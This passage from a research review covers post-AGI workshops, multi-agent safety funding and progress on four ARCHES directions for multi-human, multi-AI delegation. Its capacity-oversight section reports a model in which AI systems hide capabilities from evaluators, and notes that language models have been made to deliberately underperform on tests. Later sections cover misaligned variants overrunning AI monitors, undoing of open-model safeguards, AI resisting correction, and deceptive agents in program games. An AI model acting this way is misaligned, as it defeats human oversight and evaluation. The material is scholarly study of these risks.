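Eleven of the thirteen talks were conceptual, one presented a formal model and one presented data. The talks with the model and the data took up 13 of the 127 recorded minutes. Three of the conceptual talks are borderline because MacInnes discussed historical episodes, Casper showed a chart about open models, and Yelizarova drew on evidence about wealth. Even if all three counted as data, eight of the thirteen talks would still be conceptual.

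### Competition between values and between states

Joe Carlsmith gave the longest talk. He asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", agents that want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Good values can be a handicap in such a contest because they rule out some strategies. An optimistic answer is the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever ruthless agents do and so have no inherent disadvantage. Schaeffer (2025), who attended, noted in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* that this might not hold for many reasons. One difficulty is that a group that values human judgment cannot copy a strategy of removing people from every decision without giving up that value.

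Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, made a similar argument about states, based on joint work with Allan Dafoe. A state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. A harmless-looking technology can therefore leave people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit welfare. Schaeffer wondered whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The talk's conclusion applied only "under sufficiently competitive conditions". Unless somebody measures competition separately, a defender can explain any state that keeps its welfare system by saying competition was too weak.

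Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, spoke next and rebutted MacInnes. Using evolutionary game theory, he argued that when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain welfare. A simpler repeated game shows one way this could happen. Suppose each state gains 3 units of strength a year while both maintain welfare. If one state cuts welfare, it gains 5 that year, but its rival then does the same and both gain only 1 a year from then on. The state that cuts first gains 2 extra units once and loses 2 in every later year. A state therefore does better to maintain welfare if it values each year's gains more than half as much as the previous year's.

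This kind of restraint is harder to sustain among many rivals, because they may not notice one state's cuts or may not want to respond. Historians could check whether welfare survived more often in rivalries between two states than in rivalries among many. The exchange lasted under twenty minutes, but it produced a condition that research could test, which few of the other talks did.

### What became of the talks, and what Duvenaud concluded

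A paper that grew out of a talk would be some evidence that the workshop had led to research, but several speakers presented existing work. Tianyi Alex Qiu gave the only talk with data, on how AI output can influence what people write and lock in a belief or practice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which Qiu co-wrote on the same subject, had appeared the month before. Ryan Lowe's talk drew on his institute's work on "Full-stack Alignment", and MacInnes had already been working with Dafoe. A longer version of Carlsmith's talk, with a transcript, makes the argument easier to criticize but doesn't test it. In these cases the workshop gave people a chance to hear existing ideas and disagree with them.

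Duvenaud was modest about what it had achieved. He wished the organizers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones. He thought that experts speculated too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish, and that more precise hypotheses would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking was.

Some speakers came close to a hypothesis of this kind. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust sorted futures by whether AI augments or replaces human labor and whether access to AI is broad or curtailed, and her organization was working with Metaculus to forecast these scenarios. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organization Transluce, proposed flooding the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values so that later models would learn from them. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of a small model, only one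 of them on such examples, and comparing their behavior in situations the examples didn't cover. An audience member suggested studying how corporations drift from their shareholders' interests and what has been done to stop them, and records for such a study already exist.

Duvenaud also concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which human interests are respected after AGI. He wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Raymond D, another organizer, doubts that property rights would hold.

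Duvenaud hoped the workshop would make more people realize that there was basically no plan, but worried that it would instead give the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation. A full program of talks could likewise be mistaken for progress. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which had supported the workshop, that researchers needed to find the relevant expertise, identify important disagreements and "begin building a new field of research". This suggests that the field barely existed in the summer of 2025.

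### San Diego and Berkeley

The next workshop, on post-AGI economics, culture and governance, took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, overlapping with the first day of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Attendance was free but by invitation. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* assumes that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it. These assumptions isolate the problem of gradual disempowerment, since any loss of human influence would then have to come from how people and institutions use AI. They also limit how useful the discussion could be to someone who expects control to fail first.

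Three of the nine titles in the draft program were directly about human power. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind was to speak on resisting disempowerment, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh on "Taking post-AGI human power seriously". Deger Turan, who is also behind the planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, was to present "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control". Other speakers planned to discuss the economics of transformative AI, the difference between automation and augmentation, and what a universal basic income would involve.

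Titles alone are not enough to sort these talks the way the Vancouver talks can be sorted. For example, Steinhardt's Vancouver talk was titled "Post-AGI Game Theory", which suggests a formal model, but its summary describes a proposal about training data. After the San Diego workshop, the organizers saw some agreement on useful ways to approach the problem, but still no good answer to how the world could go well for people after AGI.

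The organizers announced another workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven in Berkeley. The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists ten speakers, including Critch and Krueger, who wrote ARCHES. Critch's talk was titled "Schelling Goodness" and Krueger's was titled "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI", but neither title clearly matches any of the four directions for multi/multi delegation.

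Seb Krier's title, "Coasian Bargaining at Scale", fits that setting better. It refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient agreement whoever holds the legal rights at the start. If a factory's noise disturbs its neighbors, either the factory pays them to put up with it or they pay the factory to stop. AI agents might lower the cost of bargaining enough for millions of people to make such deals at once. But an efficient agreement can still be unfair, because people who start with few rights have little to sell. Lower bargaining costs could therefore make an economy more efficient while most people lose influence over it.

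The organizers' questions had changed little in ten months. Before the Vancouver workshop, they asked whether Malthusian conditions, in which competition leaves nothing to spare, necessarily make it hard to preserve uncompetitive values. Before the Berkeley workshop, they asked whether any equilibria preserve non-competitive human values. Ten months is a short time, and a good question can stay open for decades, but if the workshops were building on one another's results, the announcements should begin to include narrower questions, such as whether the number of rival states matters.

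### A separate workshop in Rio de Janeiro

The Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop, held at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026, had a similar name but different organizers. Nobody on its organizing committee had co-written the 2025 paper. According to ICLR, the workshop was about how widely available AGI would reshape scientific inquiry, the economy of knowledge and society, and whether people would remain central to discovery. It focused mainly on science, and one of its two paper tracks included economics and governance.

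The invited talks had the same emphasis. Diyi Yang of Stanford gave the talk closest to the subject of human influence, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2026). Other talks covered the computing power that models use while answering, algorithms that keep generating new problems, and advice for young researchers.

P-AGI's *Call For Papers* limited papers to four pages, excluding references and appendices, and invited early results, critiques and speculative work. The papers were non-archival, so their authors could publish them elsewhere later, and reviewers did not know who had written each paper. These rules are sensible for a workshop that wants new ideas, but acceptance under them is weak evidence that a paper's conclusions are right. The workshop accepted Sahoo's simulation of policy myopia, in which human capacity could only decline.

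The papers at ICLR's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* are harder to count by type than the talks in Vancouver, because the workshop schedule lists thirteen groups of authors without titles. The schedule also omits Sahoo, so it is incomplete. It includes Fazl Barez, who spoke in Vancouver, and Alex Tamkin, who was on the San Diego program, so the two communities overlap. Sahoo's paper shows that the idea of gradual disempowerment had reached a venue that its originators did not run.

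Other workshops have focused on remedies. On 5 July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, and the Foresight Institute held one in Seoul on using AI to strengthen democracy. *Supercooperation*, the foundation's summary of the workshop, describes Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that uses an AI chatbot to collect citizens' problems and turn these conversations into law. Researchers could study this now by following a few hundred complaints from the chatbot to the party's proposals, and checking how many were included and whether the citizens still recognized them.

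### Ten million dollars for multi-agent safety

Five funders issued a joint $10 million funding call in 2026: the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that in most cases today a single actor runs a team of AI agents, but that agents from different actors are beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure. In ARCHES's terms, this is a move from single/multi to multi/multi delegation. The funders think focusing only on the safety of individual models is not enough.

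The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* has only a weak link to ARCHES. It includes Critch and Krueger's report as one of thirteen earlier works in a list that begins with Marvin Minsky in 1986. The call's stated subject is multi-agent safety, and people can lose influence without any failure of multi-agent safety. For example, researchers could use a grant to simulate a market with a thousand agents from fifty companies and discover what makes its prices unstable. The result could be excellent, but they would learn nothing about human influence unless they also measured what customers, workers or owners could still change.

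The call is for research, not just discussion. It covers foundational work on emergent behavior, collective risks and coordination, and tools for monitoring and governing such systems, according to *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a University at Albany notice for its staff. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it expects market forces to solve some of these problems and wants to fund work on those that would otherwise be neglected. That division is reasonable, because a company has more reason to stop its own agents from wasting its money than to study what they do to people who are not its customers.

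Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years. The deadline was in early August 2026, and the funders expected to announce decisions in the autumn. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million or thirty-three at $300,000. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads and equipment, it would pay for 25 people for two years, more than twice the five to ten full-time staff that *Aligning what?* estimated for a related field. The comparison is loose because the subjects only partly overlap, but one call of this size could clearly change how much work gets done.

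Smaller programs ask for similar kinds of output. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) accepted only research proposals, not education or advocacy, and added an early-career track. The first grant on that track gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor, roughly $65,000, for 2025–2026. The foundation says she aims to develop practical measures of AI systems' capacity for coercion and to model the resulting risks. The same capacity may also help people cooperate, because a system that can make credible threats can also make credible promises. If the project succeeds, it would give other researchers a defined quantity to use, but that quantity would measure the capacity for coercion, and gradual disempowerment does not require coercion.

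The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security comes a little closer in its wording. The institute seeks coordination that preserves individual autonomy and a diversity of values among the agents. One of the projects it had already funded aimed to build agents with better cooperation and "reduced disempowerment behaviors". That phrase appears to refer to what an agent does to others around it, as in Yang and colleagues' grid experiments, rather than to whether a society's institutions still depend on people.

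Besides these calls, programs such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project fund AI safety research, and researchers sometimes study gradual disempowerment with grants that do not mention it.

### From applications to results

Interest in the neighboring field of cooperative AI is growing. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports in *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* that it received 240 applications for its doctoral fellowships, up 35 percent from about 178 the year before, and chose 14 people. One fellow will look for the internal circuits that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will build a test environment for groups of AI agents that do research, with decoy agents to expose collusion.

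The foundation reasonably takes the applications as a sign of rapidly growing interest, but a fellowship in its second year also attracts more applicants because more people have heard of it. Funding can also change researchers' vocabulary faster than it changes their research. If a large funder named gradual disempowerment in its next call, many more proposals would mention it within months, and some would describe projects that the applicants had planned anyway. A reviewer could check whether the call had changed the research by comparing the applicants' methods and measurements with those in their earlier work.

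The lack of papers from the $10 million call in October 2026 is no evidence against the field. A two-year project that starts in January 2027 would end in December 2028, and its main paper might not appear until 2029. The Vancouver workshop took place about fifteen months ago, which is enough time for a short theoretical paper or a simulation but not for a long historical study or an indicator with several years of data.

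Funders could make results easier to judge by asking grantees who study human influence to state at the start what they will measure, what they expect to find and what result would count against that expectation. For example, a grantee who studies delegation in local councils might predict that councillors will reject fewer AI-drafted proposals each year, and agree to publish the figures even if rejections rise. This would take little extra effort and would supply the precise hypotheses that Duvenaud found lacking in Vancouver.

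## Progress on the four ARCHES multi-human, multi-AI directions

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger proposed research directions for multi/multi delegation and described a practical first step for each. Researchers have had over six years to work on these directions, and the work that exists now can be compared with those first steps.

### Capacity oversight criteria

Direction 26 concerns the resources a group would need to build a "prepotent" AI system, one that could cause humanity to lose control irreversibly. Critch and Krueger compared audits of groups with those resources to American farm regulations, some of which apply only to farms above a certain land area, production level or amount of stored fuel.

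As a first step, ARCHES suggested measuring how processing speed, memory and parallel computing translate into the ability to beat people or other programs at games. The hope was that this would eventually lead to a theory that could predict which of two systems would dominate without making them compete. Two countries could use such a theory to write a treaty in which each promised not to build systems that would dominate the other.

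Andy Jones came close to the first step in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained programs to play the board game Hex and showed that experiments on small boards, which need little computing, could predict how well a given amount of computing would do on larger ones. He aimed to forecast the results of experiments that need much more computing, and predicting results in Hex is very different from making predictions about companies or states.

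Lawmakers set thresholds without waiting for a theory. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A California law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading closed models. Compute could become a worse guide as training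 methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2024 would need about 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026. The EU law partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Capability is closer to danger than compute is, but these thresholds work only if tests reveal the capability. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyzes a rule under which people halt any AI system they know to be highly capable. If continuing is worth $V$ to the system and evaluators detect concealment with probability $\eta$, hiding its ability pays whenever the cost of hiding is below

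$$(1-\eta)V$$

For example, if continuing is worth 10 and evaluators catch six attempts in ten, hiding is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 4. When highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide, including the aligned ones, so evaluators learn nothing about capability from the tests and concealment is no evidence of bad intentions. The result assumes that AI systems understand the rule and value continuing. But researchers have gotten language models to deliberately underperform on tests, so the concern is not purely theoretical.

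Thresholds for single models can also miss what groups of agents do together, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. Mohseni recommends monitoring not only capability but also dependence, meaning how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems need still requires people. Dependence is closer to the tipping points that Kulveit and colleagues wanted researchers to find. The EU and California thresholds don't measure it, and they have no clear connection to ARCHES.

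### Social contract learning

Critch and Krueger give an example of the unwritten terms that AI systems should respect under Direction 27. Alice and Bob work for different companies and are dating. Alice offers to have her employer buy Bob's products at an exorbitant price. Bob's company would profit, but even if he has never read the relevant law, he might refuse because he senses that she would be betraying her employer's trust.

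ARCHES describes self-driving cars as a good place to start. When two such cars meet, each must protect its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer, while also respecting the other car and its passenger. Manufacturers must also prevent cars that behave sensibly on their own from causing traffic jams together.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan made progress on learning norms in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024). Their simulated agents assume that most others follow some shared set of rules and work out the rules by watching who complies and who doesn't. Newcomers learned existing rules quickly, and groups that started with different beliefs about the rules came to agree. The work is close to what Direction 27 describes, except that no people took part.

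Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI serve people with different values, is less close to these directions. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model asked whether shops should open on Sundays might present the range of reasonable views, answer from whichever viewpoint the user requests, or match the population, saying yes 60 percent of the time if 60 percent of people would. Each aim concerns one model and many people, so this research is mostly multi/single.

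A further problem in multi/multi delegation is that agents that have each learned a sensible norm can still conflict. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) provides an example. Each strategy was a plain-language document that every player could see. In each round, a language model read two of the documents and decided whether the player in charge would split a sum equally or keep all of it.

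One strategy, Chivalry, treated others the way those others would treat somebody who always shares. Another, Cooperation coalition, refused to share with anyone who shared with exploiters, because such generosity keeps exploitation profitable. Both norms encourage cooperation, but the two strategies took everything from each other. Better learning would not have prevented this, because each was applying its own norm correctly.

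Work on aligning AI and institutions together has the clearest link to the gradual disempowerment literature. The 2025 paper on Full-Stack Alignment argues that an AI system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with what other people value. For example, a bank's assistant might follow an instruction to make fees hard to notice. The paper, which Ryan Lowe's talk in Vancouver drew on, proposes richer ways to represent values but is mainly a research agenda.

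Learning norms could also fail by contributing to gradual disempowerment. If people grow used to AI systems making decisions for them, a system that learns from their behavior could infer that the social contract permits this. It would then comply with the contract while helping to reduce human influence.

### Reimplementation security

Direction 28 would, for example, stop a landlord from modifying a rental agent so that it lies to tenants' agents. Critch and Krueger suggested starting with program obfuscation, which makes a program hard to understand but keeps it usable. The first task was to find methods that suit machine learning and don't slow it down much. They also proposed improving intruder detection in cloud computing, and monitoring supply chains to find large stocks of computing hardware.

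Simple obfuscation now looks weak against an attacker who can ask an AI to read the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs that play a repeated game and asked whether each would always cooperate with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6 percent of the original programs and 84.2 percent after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. They were testing how well models understand code, not how to protect it, and stronger cryptographic methods might do better.

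Most other work on tampering concerns models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training can often undo this. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build safeguards that would survive such training in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues then found that modest changes to an attack could defeat safeguards of this kind.

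In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead removed dangerous material from the training data, which left less knowledge for an attacker to bring back. This protection lasted longer, but the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Overall, researchers can make harmful modification harder but cannot rule it out.

This research mainly concerns a developer who releases a model and a stranger who misuses it, not several parties whose AI systems must interact. Casper spoke in Vancouver, so the communities overlap, but the misuse of open models would be a problem even if neither ARCHES nor the 2025 paper had been written.

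If people cannot prevent modification, they may still be able to stop modified systems from spreading. In part of Mohseni's model, AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned variant leaves 10 percent of its resources to people and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate 40 percent of the resources of those they catch. Misaligned variants then lose an average of 20 percent, more than the 10 percent they keep by leaving people nothing, so they die out.

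But the monitors may be AI systems from the same population. Detection then gets worse as misaligned variants spread, and the variants take over once they pass a tipping point of 50 percent. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

Critch and Krueger also warn that a powerful AI system could use stronger protection to stop people from correcting it. Obfuscation also conflicts with the approach they suggest for Direction 29, which relies on programs reading one another's code. An independent inspector might reconcile the two by confirming how a program behaves without publishing its code.

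### Human-compatible equilibria

Direction 29, the search for roles in which nobody gains by replacing the human, is the closest of the four to gradual disempowerment. Critch and Krueger give the example of a small-business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire search-ranking firms, so she lets such a firm choose her layout, then her headlines, and eventually write whole posts. Each step helps her keep up, but by the end the firm has replaced her as the writer.

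They argue that a person might lose a role to software by being slower, making worse decisions, or being harder to trust. Trust is harder because people can inspect a program's records but not a human mind, so even someone who is fast and skilled enough could lose work that depends on it.

To study this, they used program equilibrium, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a computer program to play a game for them, and each program can read the other's code. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by replacing their own.

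The prisoner's dilemma shows what this can achieve. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the ordinary game, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", each gets 3. If one player submits something else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

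That program is fragile, because it would defect against a copy that differed by a single comma, and it could never cooperate with a human. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that gets around this. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent. If $\epsilon$ is 5 percent, two such programs stop after an average of 20 runs and always cooperate. A program that always defects has an expected payoff of only 1.2 against one of them. Oesterheld also shows that this program cooperates with programs that cooperate when they can prove their opponent will.

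*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates Tennenholtz's theorem that any feasible outcome can be a program equilibrium if each player gets more than the others could force them down to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Finding a cooperative equilibrium is therefore not the main difficulty. Some equilibria leave one player with barely more than that minimum, so a stable role for humans could still be a very bad one.

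### Putting a human into the game

A human is not a program, so Critch and Krueger define a human-compatible equilibrium as a triple, $(H, P, Q)$. $H$ is the human, $Q$ is the AI system, and $P$ is a program that models the human's decisions. The triple must meet two conditions:

- $P$ and $Q$ are in program equilibrium, so nobody gains by replacing either program.
- The way $P$ plays against $Q$ is an excellent prediction of how $H$ plays against $Q$.

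They do not specify how accurate an "excellent" model is, but the prisoner's dilemma illustrates how accurate it might need to be. Suppose $Q$ cooperates when its model predicts that the person will cooperate, and the model is right with probability $a$ whether the person cooperates or defects. The person's expected payoff is $3a$ from cooperating and $a + 5(1-a)$ from defecting, so cooperating is better only if $a$ is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

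Even an accurate model might not be enough, because a person, unlike a program bound by its code, can change their mind after $Q$ has made its prediction. Defecting then gives them a higher payoff whatever $Q$ has decided, as taking both boxes did in Naito and Shirado's experiments. People may therefore need a way to commit themselves as well as a way to show their intentions.

Another weakness of the definition is that an employer could replace the person with $P$ if $P$ plays exactly as the person would. Suppose a human brings in 11 and costs 4 in wages, leaving the employer 7. $P$ would leave the employer almost 11 if it cost little to run. The triple would then preserve human-like behavior in the role but not the human's job, unless somebody valued having an actual person there.

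### What being human must be worth

In the simplest human-compatible game, the other party asks "Are you human?" and rewards only those who pass the check. Critch and Krueger, who describe this game, wonder whether it is the only kind in which a human is irreplaceable in practice.

Suppose an AI system earns a firm 10 in some role and a human earns it 7, both after costs. The firm keeps the human only if being human is worth at least 3 to someone the firm deals with. A bereaved family might pay a funeral home that much extra to plan the burial with a person. If the AI system improves and earns 15, the family's preference must be worth at least 8.

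An AI system that can pass as human weakens this protection. If families pay 5 extra for a human and the AI system passes the check with probability $f$, the human stays only if

$$7 + 5 \ge 10 + 5f$$

That requires $f$ to be no more than 40 percent. Licensing or in-person checks might therefore protect the job more than extra training would.

The protection also depends on who the other parties are. Suppose firms mostly deal with one another, and human staff will pay 5 extra to deal with a human while AI systems will pay nothing extra. The expected reward for keeping a human is at least 3 only if people hold at least 60 percent of the roles at other firms. If every firm makes the more profitable choice, the economy moves towards all-human staff if it starts above 60 percent and towards no human staff if it starts below. Once the AI system earns more than 12, even an entirely human economy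 is unstable.

This example has the main features of gradual disempowerment, since each replacement is sensible for the firm and makes the next one more likely. But in the same example, a law or custom that keeps enough people in their roles could sustain itself, at least while the difference in earnings is small.

### Leverage over AI

Mohseni's paper is the closest later formal work on Direction 29. It asks when exchange alone can leave people at least as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them. People and AI divide one unit of resources, and AI makes resources $s$ times as productive in human hands. In the version with explicit formulas, people then need a share of $1/s$ to be as well off as before. The AI can produce a fraction $\theta$ of its full output without human help. If a share of $1/s$ is also enough to sustain the work that people do for the AI,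 an agreement that benefits both sides is possible only if

$$\frac{1}{s} < 1-\theta$$

The right-hand side is what people contribute, which is the most an uncaring AI would give them. If $s$ is 10, people need a tenth of the resources, and exchange can work until the AI can produce 90 percent of its output alone. The AI's capability does not appear in the condition, so a brilliant AI that still needs people could be a better partner than a mediocre one that doesn't.

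An agreement that could benefit people may still leave them worse off. Suppose $s$ is 10 and people need only 5 percent of the resources to keep working. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would offer them exactly 5 percent, which is worth about 62 percent of what they had before AI. They would accept if refusing would leave them with even less. They would then be much worse off, even though nobody has replaced them and the AI may depend on them completely. A human-compatible equilibrium in Critch and Krueger's sense therefore does not guarantee a good outcome.

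The same applies to individuals. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. In the funeral home, a human who brings in the extra 5 is worth 12 to the firm, 2 more than the AI system. But if a hundred equally good people apply, the firm can keep the extra 2, because although AI can't replace humans in this role, any of the applicants would do.

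If the AI no longer needs people and they cannot make it worse off, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. When $s$ is 10 and the AI has overwhelming bargaining power, it must give human well-being a weight of about 73 percent if its output per unit of resources is 10, and 99.6 percent if that output is 1,000. The numbers depend on the units, but the weight approaches 100 percent if the AI's output per unit of resources keeps growing faster than people's. If people's output grows just as fast, the weight stays at 73 percent.

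Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI becomes less dependent on people as it grows more capable. Mohseni also accepts that an AI with no use for what people have could leave them alone, and they would then be no worse off than before. The conclusion that exchange cannot substitute for alignment therefore depends on facts about supply chains and AI goals that a model cannot establish. The condition on $\theta$ is still useful because engineers could estimate how much of the work of making chips or running power stations still requires people.

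Mohseni cites Kulveit and colleagues on how institutions depend on human labor, but does not cite ARCHES. Mohseni's model also does not use program equilibrium or cover whether a human keeps a particular role. Another related work, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), uses evolutionary game theory to study how people delegate to AI, whether they check its work, and how a society can become locked into a pattern.

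### Experiments with readable strategies

Program equilibrium was hard to put into practice before language models. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's code, but the top three ignored that code and played randomly. As late as November 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* mentioned only one published machine-learning study of program equilibrium, in which learning agents failed to reach the cooperative outcomes.

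Language models can read code well enough to change this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of other agents' strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs, read each other's programs and revise their own over ten rounds. They told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive when it helped, and some only to maximize their score. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents.

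The researchers simulated which types of agent would spread. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were each stable, but in a coin-collecting game, the agents that only maximized their score took over.

The agents' programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first round. After that, they responded more to how the opponent had played. This may be good news for people, who can build a track record even though nobody can read their minds. A newcomer would still be at a disadvantage.

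Glass's tournament comes closer to including people, since anyone can write a strategy in plain language. With the sum Glass used, a player gained about five times as much when another player shared with them as they lost by sharing themselves. A person whose written strategy a model misread as selfish could therefore lose far more than they would by being too generous. But no people took part, and a real person might not follow the strategy they wrote.

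Earlier work did include people. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) studied how people and machines adapt to each other. The study is a useful basis for predicting $H$, but it doesn't address whether anyone would replace the person with a machine.

Critch and Krueger called for a "stack overflow resistant human-compatible program equilibrium" as the next step, in which programs do not simulate each other endlessly. Researchers had largely solved endless simulation for programs by 2019, before ARCHES appeared. Nobody seems to have published the human-compatible part, a tested triple of $H$, $P$ and $Q$, although one could exist under another name.

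### Success under other names, or little added?

| Direction | Strongest result | Community | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26. Capacity oversight criteria | Legal thresholds for training compute | Lawmakers | No clear link |
| 27. Social contract learning | Simulated agents that infer shared rules by watching others | Multi-agent and cognitive science researchers | No clear link |
| 28. Reimplementation security | Filtered training data that makes some harmful modifications harder | Researchers on open-model safety | No clear link, but one researcher spoke in Vancouver |
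| 29. Human-compatible equilibria | Conditions under which exchange keeps people as well off as before AI | Formal theory, by Mohseni | Cites the 2025 paper, not ARCHES |

On a favorable reading, the directions succeeded under other names, as Critch and Krueger expected. A threshold protects people equally well whether or not its authors read ARCHES. The later work also has some continuity with ARCHES through people and funders. Critch continued to work on program games with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, and that work is cited by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, whose funders include the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute.

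On a less favorable reading, the revival of these concerns in 2025 added little to the four directions. The central idea behind Direction 29 dates from 2004, and the main attempts at tamper-resistant models began before the gradual disempowerment paper came out. That paper was not intended to continue the directions. Mohseni's model is the main exception, though it also draws on several older literatures.

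The less favorable reading fits the origins of the work better. Useful research exists, as the favorable reading holds, but much of it solves an easier problem than the one Critch and Krueger posed. Compute thresholds apply to one developer's model at a time, pluralistic alignment usually concerns one model with many users, and tamper resistance protects one release against misuse. Research on program games involves several AI systems with different interests, but its recent experiments have no human players.
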